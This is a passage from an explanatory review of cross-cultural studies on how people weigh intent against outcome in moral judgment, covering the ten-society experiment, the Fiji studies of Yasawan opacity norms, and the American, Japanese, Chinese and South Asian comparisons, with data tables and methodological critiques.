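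The strong version claims both that people everywhere consider intent in most moral judgments and that they give it similar weight. The first claim could be true and the second false, since a society with a multiplier of 2 and one with a multiplier of 14 both consider intent. Very little could refute the weak version. A society would have to ignore every reason for every act, and people would have trouble living together if they punished a man for fighting off an attacker as severely as they punished the attacker.

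Barrett and colleagues did not design the experiment to explain the differences between societies, and they offer only conjectures. One is that rules about people's reasons may have grown more elaborate in large societies, which often need outsiders to settle disputes using explicit standards of evidence. Another is that people who attribute much illness and death to witchcraft by envious neighbours may see malice behind events that others would call accidents. They would then judge harshly because they perceive more intent, not because they give intent little weight. Curtin and colleagues later used the same data to argue that the intensity of kinship explains much of the variation.

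### Whether everyone answered the same question

Shortly after the article appeared, Sperber criticized it in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, published by Cognition and Culture. He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" or "punishment" has a similar enough meaning everywhere for researchers to compare the ratings numerically. He also complained that the article never discussed what "moral" means in any of the ten societies.

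Clark Barrett replied that an experienced ethnographer had run the study at each site and had helped to design the stories, translate them, and translate them back into the original language to check for changes in meaning. He conceded that "bad" has several senses, and someone can call a piece of tuna bad without thinking it should be punished. But he argued that the other questions showed which sense people had in mind, because those who called an act very bad generally also wanted the man punished and expected others to think badly of him.

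This is a good answer to the objection that the ratings weren't moral judgments at all, but it doesn't show that one step on the scale means the same in Shuar as in English. Some of the differences in meaning cancel out, because the effect of intent is measured as the difference between two ratings within the same society. If the local word for "bad" is milder than the English one, ratings of accidents and of deliberate acts should shift together. But if people in one place avoid the ends of the scale, the gap between the two ratings will shrink, and intent will seem to matter less there than it does.

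Sperber thought something like this had happened in Yasawa. Unlike the other groups, Yasawans gave all four offences equally mild ratings, whether or not the man had meant to commit them. Sperber suggested that they may have thought the proper answer was to point to the middle of the scale. Barrett's replies did not address this suggestion, but the second set of stories counts against its simplest form. The same Yasawans rated blows struck in self-defence or out of necessity less severely than other blows, so they were willing to use the scale to distinguish between acts.

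His other point about Yasawa, which is harder to answer, is that the theft in the story takes place between strangers, while Yasawans know nearly everyone they live among. He cites earlier fieldwork by McNamara, Norenzayan and Henrich, who found that Yasawans think it more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from a fellow villager. If they regard theft from a stranger as minor, they would assign little blame even to a deliberate thief, so learning that the theft was an innocent mistake could not reduce the blame by much.

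Hugo Mercier, whose enthusiasm for the study had provoked Sperber's post, wrote in Cognition and Culture's *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments* that the detailed results show Yasawans rating high-intent acts as worse and more deserving of punishment, but expecting a man's reputation to suffer more from a low-intent act. He wondered whether Yasawans value competence more than kindness, so that a clumsy man would lose more standing than a malicious one. Pooling the three ratings would then hide two real but opposite effects, and Barrett's argument from the agreement between the ratings, which holds for the sample as a whole, would fail in the society where the doubts are greatest. With around thirty people per society, though, such small differences could be chance, and Curtin and colleagues say the Yasawan ratings showed no difference on any of the three questions for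 most offences.

Mercier also pointed out that a wrongdoer can always make a deliberate act look like an accident, or call it one afterwards, so people who don't trust each other have reason to ignore the excuse. In half of the first set of stories, the narrator states whether the act was deliberate, which should remove this doubt. But people who have learned to treat "it was an accident" as a common lie may still disbelieve it in a story.

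In the same discussion, Thom Scott-Phillips asked how the researchers could confidently conclude that moral judgments differ if they admit that people may have interpreted the stories differently. Barrett's most cautious answer was that the results show what people in these ten places say when someone asks them these questions. He added that the team had also recorded participants' explanations of their ratings and intended to analyse them. Sperber would have preferred a study in which ethnographers first worked out which harms people in each society judge differently when the harm is accidental, and then designed local experiments. He accepted that such a study might permit only rough numerical comparisons.

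### Whether intent matters less for taboos

The team included a food taboo because earlier American experiments had suggested that innocent intent does little to excuse acts that people find impure. In four experiments with 822 participants, Young and Saxe found that participants judged accidentally poisoning a colleague's coffee much less wrong than doing it on purpose, but accidentally rinsing one's mouth with urine only slightly less wrong than doing so deliberately. Sweetman and McManus (2026) review this work in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*.

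Some psychologists take this as evidence that the mind has separate systems for judging harm and impurity. They propose, as Kupfer and colleagues summarise it, that disgust evolved to protect people from infection and unsuitable mates. A contaminated person is dangerous to be near, no matter how the contamination happened.

The multiplier of 1.5 in the ten-society experiment comes from a much wider range of people, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems, because participants in most of these societies didn't think eating a disapproved food was very bad. According to Barrett's second reply in the Cognition and Culture exchange, the American version was about eating dog meat, and people in Los Angeles rated it as neutral whether or not the man knew what he was eating. His ignorance couldn't reduce their blame, because they didn't blame him even when he knew. The Hadza version, about snake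 meat, is better evidence, because the Hadza rated it as bad in both cases. The lack of serious offence may also explain why societies didn't differ in how they treated intent for this story. That result surprised Barrett and colleagues, who had thought societies were most likely to differ on purity.

The American experiments had a different weakness, because drinking urine is stranger than poisoning a colleague, generally less serious, and something people do to themselves. Any of these differences might explain the results without a special psychology of purity. Parkinson and Byrne compared horse urine with poisonous horse medicine, which the character poured either for himself or for someone else. They found no significant difference in the effect of intent, but they had only 22 participants. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur then recruited 237 people and matched 14 pairs of acts more closely. In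 one pair, someone leaving a full lift either farts or presses the buttons for every floor. They also found no significant difference in the effect of intent.

Sweetman and McManus calculate that, with only 14 pairs, this experiment had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small difference, no matter how many people took part. They repeated it with 70 pairs and analysed the answers of 226 Americans. This time the difference was small but significant, in the direction that Young and Saxe had reported. They also reanalysed the earlier experiment with a statistical model that does not assume equal distances between the points on the rating scale, and its result became significant too.

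Intent matters only slightly less for impure acts than for harmful ones. In the experiment with the lift, intent changed wrongness ratings for harmful acts by 2.85 points on a seven-point scale. Its effect on ratings for impure acts was about half a point smaller, a reduction of less than a fifth. However, farting in a lift is a poor stand-in for incest. The more closely researchers match their harmful and impure stories for seriousness and strangeness, the less those stories resemble the taboos they wanted to study.

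Kupfer and colleagues hold that intent matters equally for disgusting and harmful acts once stories give the same information about it. They cite a forthcoming study by Sojoudi and Kupfer that found this even in Iran, where purity is prominent in morality. If the result holds up, it will be important evidence, because a special rule for purity should be easiest to find there. It is hard to weigh for now because their chapter gives neither the sample size nor the effect size. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that there is none, as the history of the lift experiment illustrates.

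Their conceptual argument is stronger. Anyone who watches one person stab another will feel horror whether or not the stabbing was deliberate, but will blame the person who did it much more if it was. In the same way, people can feel disgust at an act regardless of intent and still consider intent when they assign blame. When Astuti and Bloch asked Malagasy villagers about incest between partners who didn't know they were related, the villagers expected calamity but blamed no one. Barrett and Saxe therefore go too far when they list Malagasy incest among the violations that people judge regardless of what the partners believed.

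### Whole cultures or contexts

Barrett and Saxe, one of whom led the ten-society experiment, use its results to argue against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intent. They oppose what they call the "cultural main effect" hypothesis, which holds that each society has a general level of interest in mental states that affects all its moral judgments. They distinguish three versions, in which people in some societies might ignore mental states because they gain little from considering them, might think it improper to discuss them, or might never have learned to use them in moral judgment.

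They propose instead that people everywhere consider intent in some contexts and ignore it in others, and that these contexts are broadly similar across societies. They expect intent to matter more when observers are judging a competent, high-status individual, and when they want to express indignation. They expect it to matter less when observers are judging a group, an inherently dangerous act or a breach of a taboo, and when they want to restore peace. The ten-society experiment varied only the type of offence and the reason for it, so it can't show whether status matters, or whether people who want peace judge differently from people who are indignant.

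Barrett and Saxe compare three variances in the effect of intent, all from the first set of stories. The effect varied about as much between offences (0.25) as between societies (0.26). The variance for particular combinations of offence and society was more than twice as large, at 0.64. They conclude that context matters much more than any general difference between societies in the effect of intent.

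The comparison with 0.64 doesn't support that conclusion, because the offence-by-society term measures how much societies disagree about how serious particular offences are, averaged over high and low intent. If the Himba thought theft unusually serious and the Martu thought it trivial, this variance would grow even if both peoples gave intent the same weight.

A fairer comparison uses only the terms that involve intent. Barrett and colleagues fitted another model that let the effect of intent differ for each combination of society and offence, and found a variance of 0.23 for that term.

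| Source of variation in the effect of intent | Variance |
|---|---|
| Between societies, across all offences | 0.26 |
| Between offences, across all societies | 0.25 |
| Particular to a society and an offence (from the additional model) | 0.23 |

These three numbers are nearly equal. They are consistent with general differences between societies, differences between offences that hold across most societies, and local exceptions. The figure for offences depends on which four the researchers chose. It would probably have been smaller if they had replaced the food taboo with a second kind of theft.

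Part of Barrett and Saxe's case still holds. They deny that any known society disregards mental states altogether, and only Yasawa comes close to doing so in the ten-society experiment. This fits badly with the version of the whole-culture view that says some people have never learned to use mental states in moral judgment, since nine of the ten societies distinguished high from low intent for at least one offence, and researchers have since run more detailed experiments in Fiji. But societies could all consider intent sometimes and still differ greatly in how much weight they usually give it. Barrett and Saxe accept that cultures differ, so the remaining dispute is about how general those differences are.

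They also suggest that some of the apparent differences come from beliefs about reasonable care. People who depend on scarce water may think that nobody should put anything into a shared supply, so they blame the man who thought the substance was harmless for taking the risk. This explanation is plausible for poisoning but works less well for theft, because picking up a bag is not dangerous. Yet the effect of intent varied about three times as much between societies for theft as for poisoning. They could reply that societies also differ in how carefully they expect a person to check whose bag it is. To test that, researchers would have to ask what the man should have done, as well as what he meant to do.

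If the whole-culture view is right and each society has a general level of interest in intent, the societies that excuse a mistaken theft should also excuse a mistaken blow. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa rank highest in both sets of stories. Yasawa, where intent had no significant effect in the first set, rejected mistake and insanity as excuses in the second. This gives the view some support, but the same people answered both sets, so a local habit of giving more or less extreme ratings would produce the same consistency.

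## Experiments in Fiji on accidents, failed attempts and attention to thoughts

In the ten-society experiment, intent affected the judgments of Yasawan villagers less than those of any other group. Because that experiment included no failed attempts, it couldn't show whether Yasawans give intent little weight or doubt that the harm was accidental. McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, added failed attempts to the stories and compared Yasawans with a second group of Fijians and with North Americans.

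### Two groups of Fijians

Yasawans are indigenous Fijians, or iTaukei. They fish and grow food in villages of roughly 70 to 150 adults, and relatives organise most of the shared work, from distributing food to building houses. They also have a norm, called opacity of mind, that a person's thoughts are private and should not be discussed. Indo-Fijians descend from labourers the British began bringing from India in 1879. Most of those in the study lived in Lovu, a village near the city of Lautoka on Fiji's main island. Like Yasawans, Indo-Fijians depend heavily on their families and have a strong sense of hierarchy, but they have no norm against talking about other people's thoughts.

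This lets researchers separate two explanations. If putting relationships first makes people care less about intent, both groups of Fijians should give it less weight than North Americans do. If the opacity norm is responsible, only the Yasawans should. The two Fijian groups live under the same government and in the same climate, and have had similar amounts of schooling (about 9 and 11 years on average, compared with 14 for the North Americans).

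The two groups also differ in other ways. The Yasawans are Protestants, while Indo-Fijians are mostly Hindu or Muslim and tend to work for wages or grow sugar cane. Because there is only one group of each kind, any of these differences could explain why they judge differently.

### Accidents compared with failed attempts

The first experiment had 151 Yasawans, 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 North Americans (203 Canadian students and the rest American adults recruited online). Each participant judged four stories. The stories covered the four offences from the ten-society experiment, breaches of social taboos and failures to cooperate, and varied both whether the character meant harm and whether harm occurred. McNamara and colleagues adapted the details to each group, so the forbidden food was shark in Yasawa, meat for an Indo-Fijian vegetarian, and pork for a North American who keeps kosher.

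Participants rated how good or bad each act was on a scale from −2 to +2. Comparing accidents with failed attempts shows whether people give more weight to outcome or intent, because an accident involves harm without intent and a failed attempt the reverse. Yasawans rated accidents slightly worse than failed attempts, while the other groups rated failed attempts much worse.

| Rating of how good or bad the act was | Yasawans | Indo-Fijians | North Americans |
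|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, compared with a failed attempt | 0.20 worse | 0.85 better | 0.50 better |
| Accident, compared with deliberate harm | 0.29 better | 1.36 better | 0.66 better |
| Accident, compared with harmless conduct | 0.81 worse | 1.13 worse | 0.78 worse |
| Average effect of intent | 0.45 | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| Average effect of outcome | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The last two rows can be calculated from the first three. For example, the average effect of intent is the mean of two gaps, one between accidents and deliberate harm and the other between harmless conduct and failed attempts.

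McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans consider intent but place more emphasis on outcome than the other groups do. This is true of outcome's weight relative to intent, but not of its effect alone. A bad outcome lowered Yasawan ratings by 0.65 points, more than it lowered North American ratings but less than it lowered Indo-Fijian ones. Yasawans stand out because intent affected their ratings so little, so calling them "outcome-focused" wrongly suggests that they give harm itself unusual weight.

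The Indo-Fijians gave intent the most weight of the three groups, so an emphasis on relationships isn't enough to make people disregard intent. Kupfer and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that judgments rely more on outcomes where people have dense kinship obligations or a strongly collectivist outlook, but the Indo-Fijians are a counterexample. When McNamara and colleagues asked how the victim had fared, Indo-Fijians rated the outcome of the accidents as slightly positive, so some of them may have been lenient towards accidents because they didn't think much harm had been done.

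McNamara and colleagues report that each group weighed intent against outcome in much the same way across all six kinds of offence. This fits poorly with Barrett and Saxe's view that apparent differences between whole cultures are better explained by how each culture treats particular contexts. Barrett and Saxe could reply that the stories varied the offence but not the wrongdoer's status or the reason for judging him, which they also expect to matter.

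The result is unlikely to come from how the Yasawans used the rating scale, which Sperber had questioned in the Cognition and Culture exchange. If they had avoided strong ratings, all the gaps between their ratings would have shrunk. Their gap between accidents and deliberate harm was less than half the North Americans', but their gap between accidents and harmless conduct was just as large. Differences in scale use are more likely to distort comparisons of how harshly two groups rate the same story, and McNamara and colleagues advise caution about those comparisons.

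The results for punishment are less clear. Yasawans thought accidents deserved 0.15 points more punishment than failed attempts, but this difference was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). In a slightly different statistical model, it was a little smaller and just short of significant (p = 0.067). More surprisingly, Yasawans and North Americans reduced punishment by almost the same amount when harm was accidental rather than deliberate (0.39 and 0.40 points), although Yasawans wanted about 0.7 points more punishment than North Americans for both kinds of harm.

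The villages are so small that McNamara and colleagues could aim for only about 30 Yasawan judgments of each version of each offence. Their model accounts for some people judging more harshly than others, but not for relatives and neighbours sharing opinions, so its margins of error may be too narrow. The 66 Yasawans in the ten-society experiment came from the same island. Agreement between the studies is therefore good evidence about Yasawa, but doesn't show that opacity norms have the same effect elsewhere.

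*God's mind on morality* (McNamara, Senanayake and colleagues, 2021), a later analysis of the same data, casts doubt on whether Yasawans normally rate accidents worse than failed attempts. The researchers had asked 90 of the Yasawans what God would think of each act, as well as what they thought themselves. These 90 rated accidents 0.40 points worse than failed attempts, whereas the difference among the other Yasawans was 0.001 points.

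The 2019 paper had reported that asking about God made no significant difference. This is compatible with the later finding, because the earlier model included an effect of the questions about God on all of a group's ratings together, but not on the gap between accidents and failed attempts. North Americans rated failed attempts worse than accidents whether or not they were asked about God. So the Yasawans' smaller concern with intent appears in both analyses, but their ranking of accidents below failed attempts seems to depend on being asked about God.

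The later analysis may also be less precise than it reports. The 712 Yasawans and North Americans in it judged four stories each, which makes 2,848 judgments, but the reported degrees of freedom imply more than 5,000. If the analysis counted the judgments twice, the true margins of error are about 40% wider than the published ones. Even then, chance would be unlikely to explain a gap of 0.40.

### Doubt about the accidents

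The stories stated what the wrongdoer knew, believed or wanted, which should have made his intent clear. To check, McNamara and colleagues asked participants to rate whether he had acted on purpose (−2) or by accident (+2). Indo-Fijians and North Americans gave the accidents average ratings of about 1.1 and 1.0. The Yasawan average was −0.09, almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

Yasawans rated deliberate harms as more intentional than accidents by 1.01 points, and failed attempts as more intentional by 0.56. They could therefore tell the versions apart, but less sharply than Saxe (2016) had reported in *Moral status of accidents*, her commentary on the ten-society experiment. She wrote that Yasawans "unambiguously identify" which acts were intentional when asked directly. An average near zero could mean that most Yasawans were unsure or unwilling to say, or that some were confident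 the harm was an accident while others were confident it wasn't.

A rough calculation suggests that this could matter a great deal. If the two ends of the scale correspond to judged intent of 1 and 0, Yasawans put judged intent at 0.52 for accidents and 0.78 for deliberate harm. Their ratings were 0.29 points worse for this rise of about 0.25, so their intent weight is about 1.15 points. North Americans put judged intent at about 0.25 for accidents, so it could have risen by at most 0.75 for deliberate harm. Their ratings were 0.66 points worse, so their intent weight is at least 0.88 points. It would equal the Yasawans' if North Americans put judged intent for deliberate harm at about 0.82.

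Differences in judged intent could therefore explain the entire gap between Yasawans and North Americans in how much better they rated accidents than deliberate harm. They can't fully explain the gap between Yasawans and Indo-Fijians, whose intent weight is at least 1.73 by the same method. These figures are only rough, because a five-point scale isn't a probability and doing something "on purpose" isn't the same as intending harm.

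The failed attempts help less than they should have, because they reveal doubt about accidents only if listeners accept that the wrongdoer in a failed attempt meant harm. Yasawans rated the failed attempts −0.65 on average, closer to the middle of the scale than to "on purpose". They seem to partly follow a norm against claiming to know others' thoughts, and so to hold back from confirming either innocence or malice.

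McNamara and colleagues offer two explanations for why a Yasawan might refuse to excuse an accident. One is that Yasawans depend so heavily on each other that someone who fails in an obligation damages many relationships whatever he meant, so they can't treat a lack of intent as an excuse. In that case, their intent weight would be low. The other is that Yasawans are reluctant to believe in accidents. They think sorcery can cause illness and death, and McNamara and colleagues take this to suggest a wider belief that hidden human intentions lie behind seemingly uncontrollable events. Similarly, ethnographers found that people in Maya communities in Mexico class both honest mistakes and deliberate lies as deception.

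Saxe suggests a third possibility, that groups differ over what a person could control or ought to know. McNamara and colleagues didn't ask about carelessness, so their data can't show whether this is true.

Saxe also points out that in the ten-society story about the man who hits someone blocking his way to a fire, somebody else has put the fire out by the time he gets there. The blow achieved nothing, so an observer who cared only about outcomes would have no reason to excuse it, but Yasawans excused it. They were much harsher on the man who mistook a play fight for an attack on his son. This may be because bystanders can see a fire but not a false belief, or because, as Saxe suggests, he should have realised the fight wasn't real.

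### Thinking about thoughts before judging

If Yasawans neglect intent because their norm gives them little practice thinking about other people's thoughts, reminding them to think about thoughts should change their judgments. McNamara and colleagues tested this with 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students. Before some stories, participants listed thoughts that God would and would not want them to have, and said whether and how God might reward or punish them for such thoughts. Before the others, they answered the same questions about actions. The Yasawans judged four stories on separate days, and half of their questions were about local ancestor spirits instead of God. The Canadians judged two stories in one session.

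After thinking about thoughts instead of actions, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment. Their ratings of accidents didn't change significantly, and neither exercise had a clear effect on the Canadians.

McNamara and colleagues summarise this as a shift towards judging failed attempts more harshly than accidents. This is true of punishment, since after thinking about thoughts, Yasawans wanted 0.65 points more punishment for a failed attempt than for an accident. They also rated the failed attempt 0.37 points worse, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The exercises affected Yasawans and Canadians differently to a statistically significant degree in their ratings of how bad the acts were, but not in their ratings of punishment.

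The experiment does show that Yasawan adults can readily condemn a bad intention that causes no harm, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have never learned to use mental states in moral judgment. How researchers present the task also affects the judgments of people without an opacity norm. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* reports that two changes to a standard procedure made both children and adults rely more on intention when judging punishment, but not when judging whether an act was acceptable.

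But thinking about thoughts didn't make Yasawans more forgiving. They rated accidents 0.66 points better than deliberate harm after thinking about actions, and 0.50 points better after thinking about thoughts. Their judgments of failed attempts didn't become more like the Canadians' either. The two groups rated failed attempts almost identically after thinking about actions, but after thinking about thoughts the Yasawans rated them about a point worse.

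If the Yasawan results are averaged in the same way as those of the first experiment, they show a different pattern from the one McNamara and colleagues emphasise.

| Yasawan ratings | Average effect of intent | Average effect of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| How bad, after thinking about actions | 1.48 | 1.99 |
| How bad, after thinking about thoughts | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| Punishment, after thinking about actions | 1.35 | 1.41 |
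| Punishment, after thinking about thoughts | 1.64 | 0.99 |

Thinking about thoughts barely changed how much intent affected ratings of how bad an act was, but it greatly reduced the effect of outcome. Yasawans no longer rated a failed attempt as much better than a successful one. When they judged punishment, intent mattered somewhat more and outcome somewhat less. The averages are imprecise because each combination of story and exercise had only about 36 Yasawan judgments.

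The experiment also had no condition in which people judged the stories without either exercise. Thinking about thoughts may have made Yasawans harsher towards failed attempts, or thinking about actions may have made them more lenient.

The statistical model held constant how deliberate each participant thought the act was. But participants were asked about this after the exercise, so the exercise may have influenced their answers, and controlling for something that a treatment changes can distort the estimate of its effect. We therefore can't conclude from this model that the exercise changed the weight participants gave to intent or outcome rather than how deliberate they thought the act was.

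The religious wording suggests a simpler explanation for the results. Listing thoughts that God punishes reminds people that a bad thought can be wrong in itself. That would make failed attempts seem worse without making accidents seem more excusable, which is the pattern McNamara and colleagues found. They chose the wording because God was familiar to both groups, and they found no significant difference between Canadian believers and non-believers, or between questions about the Christian God and questions about ancestor spirits. But all the questions mentioned punishment, so an exercise about what an ordinary person sees or believes would be a better test.

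The exercise may also have made Yasawans feel free to say things they would normally keep to themselves. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that Yasawans and North Americans might think about minds in the same way and differ only in what they consider acceptable to say. Saxe raises the same possibility about the ten-society experiment.

McNamara and colleagues can more confidently answer the objection that research tasks are unfamiliar to Yasawans and leave them less attention to spare for intent. They reply that schooling made no significant difference to the ratings and that the extra exercise should have added to the strain. Studies reviewed by Kupfer and colleagues also support them. In these studies, people given a second mental task while judging became harsher towards accidents but not more lenient towards attempted harm. But Yasawans in the first experiment were both harsher than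 North Americans towards accidents and more lenient towards failed attempts.

### What Yasawans expect God to punish

If Yasawans disregard intent only because of a norm that nobody can see into another person's mind, they might still expect God to take it into account. Their religion seems to encourage this. When *God's mind on morality* asked 108 iTaukei Fijians what pleases and displeases different authorities, roughly a quarter of the answers about the Christian God used a word for spirit or a form that indicates lasting character, compared with 2% of those about ancestor spirits and 4% of those about the police.

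Their expectations of punishment were different. The 2021 paper used participants' own ratings of how intentional an act was, and how badly it affected the victim, to predict how much they thought God would punish it.

| Extra divine punishment expected | Per point of judged intent | Per point of worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| iTaukei Fijians | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Indo-Fijians | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| North Americans | 0.10 | 0.01 |

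This is the best evidence from Fiji that doubt is not the whole explanation. The analysis uses each person's own belief about the wrongdoer's intent, and iTaukei participants who thought an act more deliberate didn't clearly expect God to punish it more. But the uncertainty range for their estimate, −0.05 to 0.11, includes the North American value. All the effects are also small. For North Americans, moving from one end of the intent scale to the other would raise the punishment they expected by only 0.4 points.

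The exercises about thoughts and actions also affected these expectations. After thinking about actions, Yasawans expected 0.41 points more punishment from the Christian God for each point worse the outcome was, but only 0.14 points more after thinking about thoughts. Judged intent made no significant difference after either exercise. Their own ratings of how bad the acts were changed in a similar way, with outcome mattering less and intent about as much as before. The results for ancestor spirits were too imprecise to show a clear pattern.

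### Children and adults

If the opacity norm shapes moral judgment, Yasawan and North American children should be more alike than the adults are, because children have had less time to learn their society's norms. McNamara found this in her doctoral dissertation, *Morality when the mind is opaque* (2016). Children in both places gave intent a similar amount of attention, while North American adults gave it more than the children did and Yasawan adults gave it less. She takes this as a sign that culture can strengthen or weaken an ability that people share.

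In the United States, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that children increasingly judge by intent between the ages of 4 and 8. Saxe notes that adults in Europe and North America encourage this change. For example, when a boy knocks his sister over, they tell her that he didn't see her and it was an accident. Saxe warns against assuming that adults elsewhere missed a stage of development that Western children complete. If Yasawan adults attend to intent less than Yasawan children do, they can't simply have stopped developing early.

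Kupfer and colleagues report that people between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more than younger adults do, and are more likely to see carelessness in them. The Yasawans in the first experiment were older than the North Americans (43 on average, compared with 29), but McNamara and colleagues found no significant effect of age. Comparing children with adults can't separate the effect of growing up from differences between generations. Yasawan children who consider intent now may still do so as adults, particularly if schooling and contact with the rest of Fiji are changing the norm.

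## Comparisons between large societies and between religions

Language models learn from very little text by people in places like Yasawa and far more from large, literate, industrial societies. Americans, Japanese, Chinese and Indians seem to differ in how they weigh intent, but not along a single scale with the West at one end. If they all weighed it in the same way, the training data would barely reflect the variation that researchers found in small villages.

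### Deeds and roles in Detroit and Japan

The best samples are nearly fifty years old. American and Japanese researchers surveyed 678 people in the Detroit area in 1977, 600 in Yokohama in 1978 and 640 in Kanazawa in 1979, choosing them at random instead of relying on volunteers. *Punishment and the Individual in the United States and Japan* (Hamilton, Sanders and colleagues, 1988) describes Yokohama as similar to Detroit and Kanazawa as a smaller city with a feudal past, where the Japanese team expected more traditional views.

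Everyone judged four stories. A boy hurts his twin brother in a fight over a baseball bat, a mother harms a four-year-old who won't sleep, a salesman sells a defective used car, and a foreman who wants to keep up production causes a worker to be injured. People heard versions that differed in the wrongdoer's state of mind and past behaviour, the seriousness of the harm, and whether someone else had influenced the wrongdoer. In Detroit and Yokohama, people also judged a robbery and one of two car accidents.

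In *Universals in Judging Wrongdoing* (1983), Hamilton and Sanders found that most of the Detroit results on judgments of responsibility held in both Japanese cities, but Japanese respondents put more emphasis on the wrongdoer's role and the social context, and Americans on the deed itself. A role can make someone answerable for a harm they neither meant nor directly caused. In an example from Zemba, who studies how people blame leaders, observers of an oil spill might blame the pilot who was at the wheel, or a supervisor who overlooked the pilot's drinking problem.

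The word "responsible" also makes the comparison less clear. According to Hagiwara (1992), the Japanese equivalent, *sekinin*, can mean either the duties of a position or blame for something that has gone wrong. Someone who calls the foreman responsible may mean that he is at fault, or only that he was in charge when the injury happened.

On punishment, Detroiters responded more than Kanazawa residents to the wrongdoer's state of mind or to the severity of the harm, while Kanazawa residents responded more to whether someone else had influenced him. This result is hard to place on a single scale from intent-minded to outcome-minded societies, because Detroiters could give more weight to both intent and outcome. In the toy formula from the first section, both weights could be lower in Kanazawa, where people could instead give more weight to social context, which the formula leaves out. Hamilton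 and colleagues mention this result only in a footnote and leave the figures to a separate appendix, so its size is unclear.

Residents of Kanazawa, the more traditional city, did not judge in a more "Japanese" way than residents of Yokohama. *Two Faces of Justice* (1994), a review of Hamilton and Sanders's book on the surveys, notes that Yokohama residents generally assigned more responsibility, but that the two groups did not clearly differ in how they used information about roles and context.

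The surveys also asked whether anything should happen to the wrongdoer.

| Share who said yes | Detroit | Kanazawa | Yokohama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy hurts his twin brother | 85% | 70% | 63% |
| Mother harms her child | 26% | 56% | 51% |
| Salesman sells a defective car | 84% | 85% | 86% |
| Foreman causes an injury | 69% | 89% | 91% |
| Driver hits a child who darts into the road | 52% | not asked | 92% |
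| Driver hits a woman on a pedestrian crossing | 76% | not asked | 100% |
| Robber shoots a shop owner | 96% | not asked | 99% |

People in all three cities were most lenient towards the mother, which fits Barrett and Saxe's expectation that context shifts judgments in similar ways across societies. But the gap of 40 percentage points for the child who darts into the road looks like strong evidence that Japanese people excuse accidents less.

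This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who wanted something to happen to the driver did not necessarily want him punished. For the four everyday stories, the researchers asked what should happen. Between 45% and 73% of the Kanazawa residents who wanted something done chose restitution, which in the story about the brothers meant an apology. Of the Detroiters who would punish the boy, 67% would spank him or take away a privilege, while only one person in Kanazawa suggested anything similar. If Yokohama residents thought about the driver as Kanazawa residents thought about the boy, many of the 92% may have wanted him to apologise or pay, much as the Malagasy villagers expected a woman who stumbled over a bucket to replace it. The accident figures also combine versions of the story in which the driver's state of mind differed.

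American coders didn't classify a single Detroit answer as restitution. Separate teams coded the answers in each country, so differences between the coders could explain some of this contrast. But when Hamilton and colleagues counted every unclassifiable Detroit answer as restitution, a large gap remained.

Apologies may also serve different purposes in the two countries. Hamilton and colleagues cite Wagatsuma and Rosett (1986), who argue that Americans look for wholehearted regret in an apology, while Japanese people look for submission to shared rules, which restores the relationship. If so, an American observer can treat an apology as evidence of the wrongdoer's state of mind, while a Japanese observer can accept it as a repair without deciding what the wrongdoer intended.

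In both countries, people were least likely to want retribution or isolation for wrongs between intimates and most likely to want them for wrongs between strangers. This does not necessarily mean they saw less malice when the wrongdoer was a relative. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge the same act as less wrong when a friend or relative commits it, though this evidence comes mostly from Western samples. They also report that few studies have tested whether the relationship changes how people perceive the wrongdoer's mental state.

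### The goal and the act

In *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility*, Plaks, Fortune and colleagues (2016) split intent into two kinds, which people in different societies may weigh differently. Distal intent means having the goal in mind while acting. Proximal intent means carrying out the act itself with awareness and control. They expected North Americans, who tend to see actions as personal choices, to care more about the goal, and East and South Asians to care more about control over the act.

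Their first experiment compared 156 students at the University of Toronto with 203 at the University of Jilin in north-eastern China. Each student read one of four versions of a story in which Barbara plans to poison her husband at a restaurant. In one version, she is thinking about killing him, but an allergy to a second dish kills him before the poison can. In another, she pours the fatal poison on purpose but is not actively thinking about killing him. Both kinds of intent are prominent in the third version, and neither is in the fourth.

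For the second experiment, which was run online, the researchers wanted 300 North Americans but forgot to restrict the survey by country, so they ended up with 69 North Americans and 224 people from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The story in this experiment was about Alex, who plans to tie up his ex-girlfriend and drown her in a lake.

The table shows average ratings of moral responsibility and blame, on a scale from 0 to 5 in the first experiment and from 0 to 6 in the second.

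| Version | Canadian | Chinese | North American | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in mind, act controlled | 4.74 | 4.10 | 5.15 | 4.75 |
| Goal in mind, act not controlled | 4.38 | 3.61 | 4.61 | 4.10 |
| Goal not in mind, act controlled | 3.73 | 4.19 | 3.52 | 4.25 |
| Neither | 3.70 | 2.50 | 3.38 | 3.86 |

The middle rows show the pattern that Plaks and colleagues predicted. Canadians and North Americans blamed the person with the goal in mind more than the person in control of the act, while the Chinese and South Asian participants blamed the person in control slightly more.

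But different factors produced most of this pattern in the two experiments. In the first, the groups differed mainly in how much control affected their ratings. Control raised Chinese ratings by an average of 1.09 points and Canadian ratings by only 0.20. In the second, they differed mainly in the effect of the goal. Having the goal in mind raised North American ratings by 1.43 points and South Asian ratings by 0.37.

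The gap between the top and bottom rows shows the combined effect of the two kinds of intent. It was 1.60 points for the Chinese students and 1.04 for the Canadians, but 0.89 for the South Asians and 1.77 for the North Americans. So intent mattered about half as much to the South Asians as to the North Americans, but at least as much to the Chinese students as to the Canadians. The Chinese–Canadian difference could be chance, and the Canadians' highest rating was so close to 5 that it had little room to rise. Still, combining the two Asian samples into one "non-Western" group would average quite different patterns.

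These experiments can't show how readily people excuse an innocent person, because Barbara and Alex are would-be murderers even in the last row, where the victim dies in an unplanned way. The ratings also mix the two causes of harsh judgment, because Plaks and colleagues averaged four questions, one of which asked how intentional the action was.

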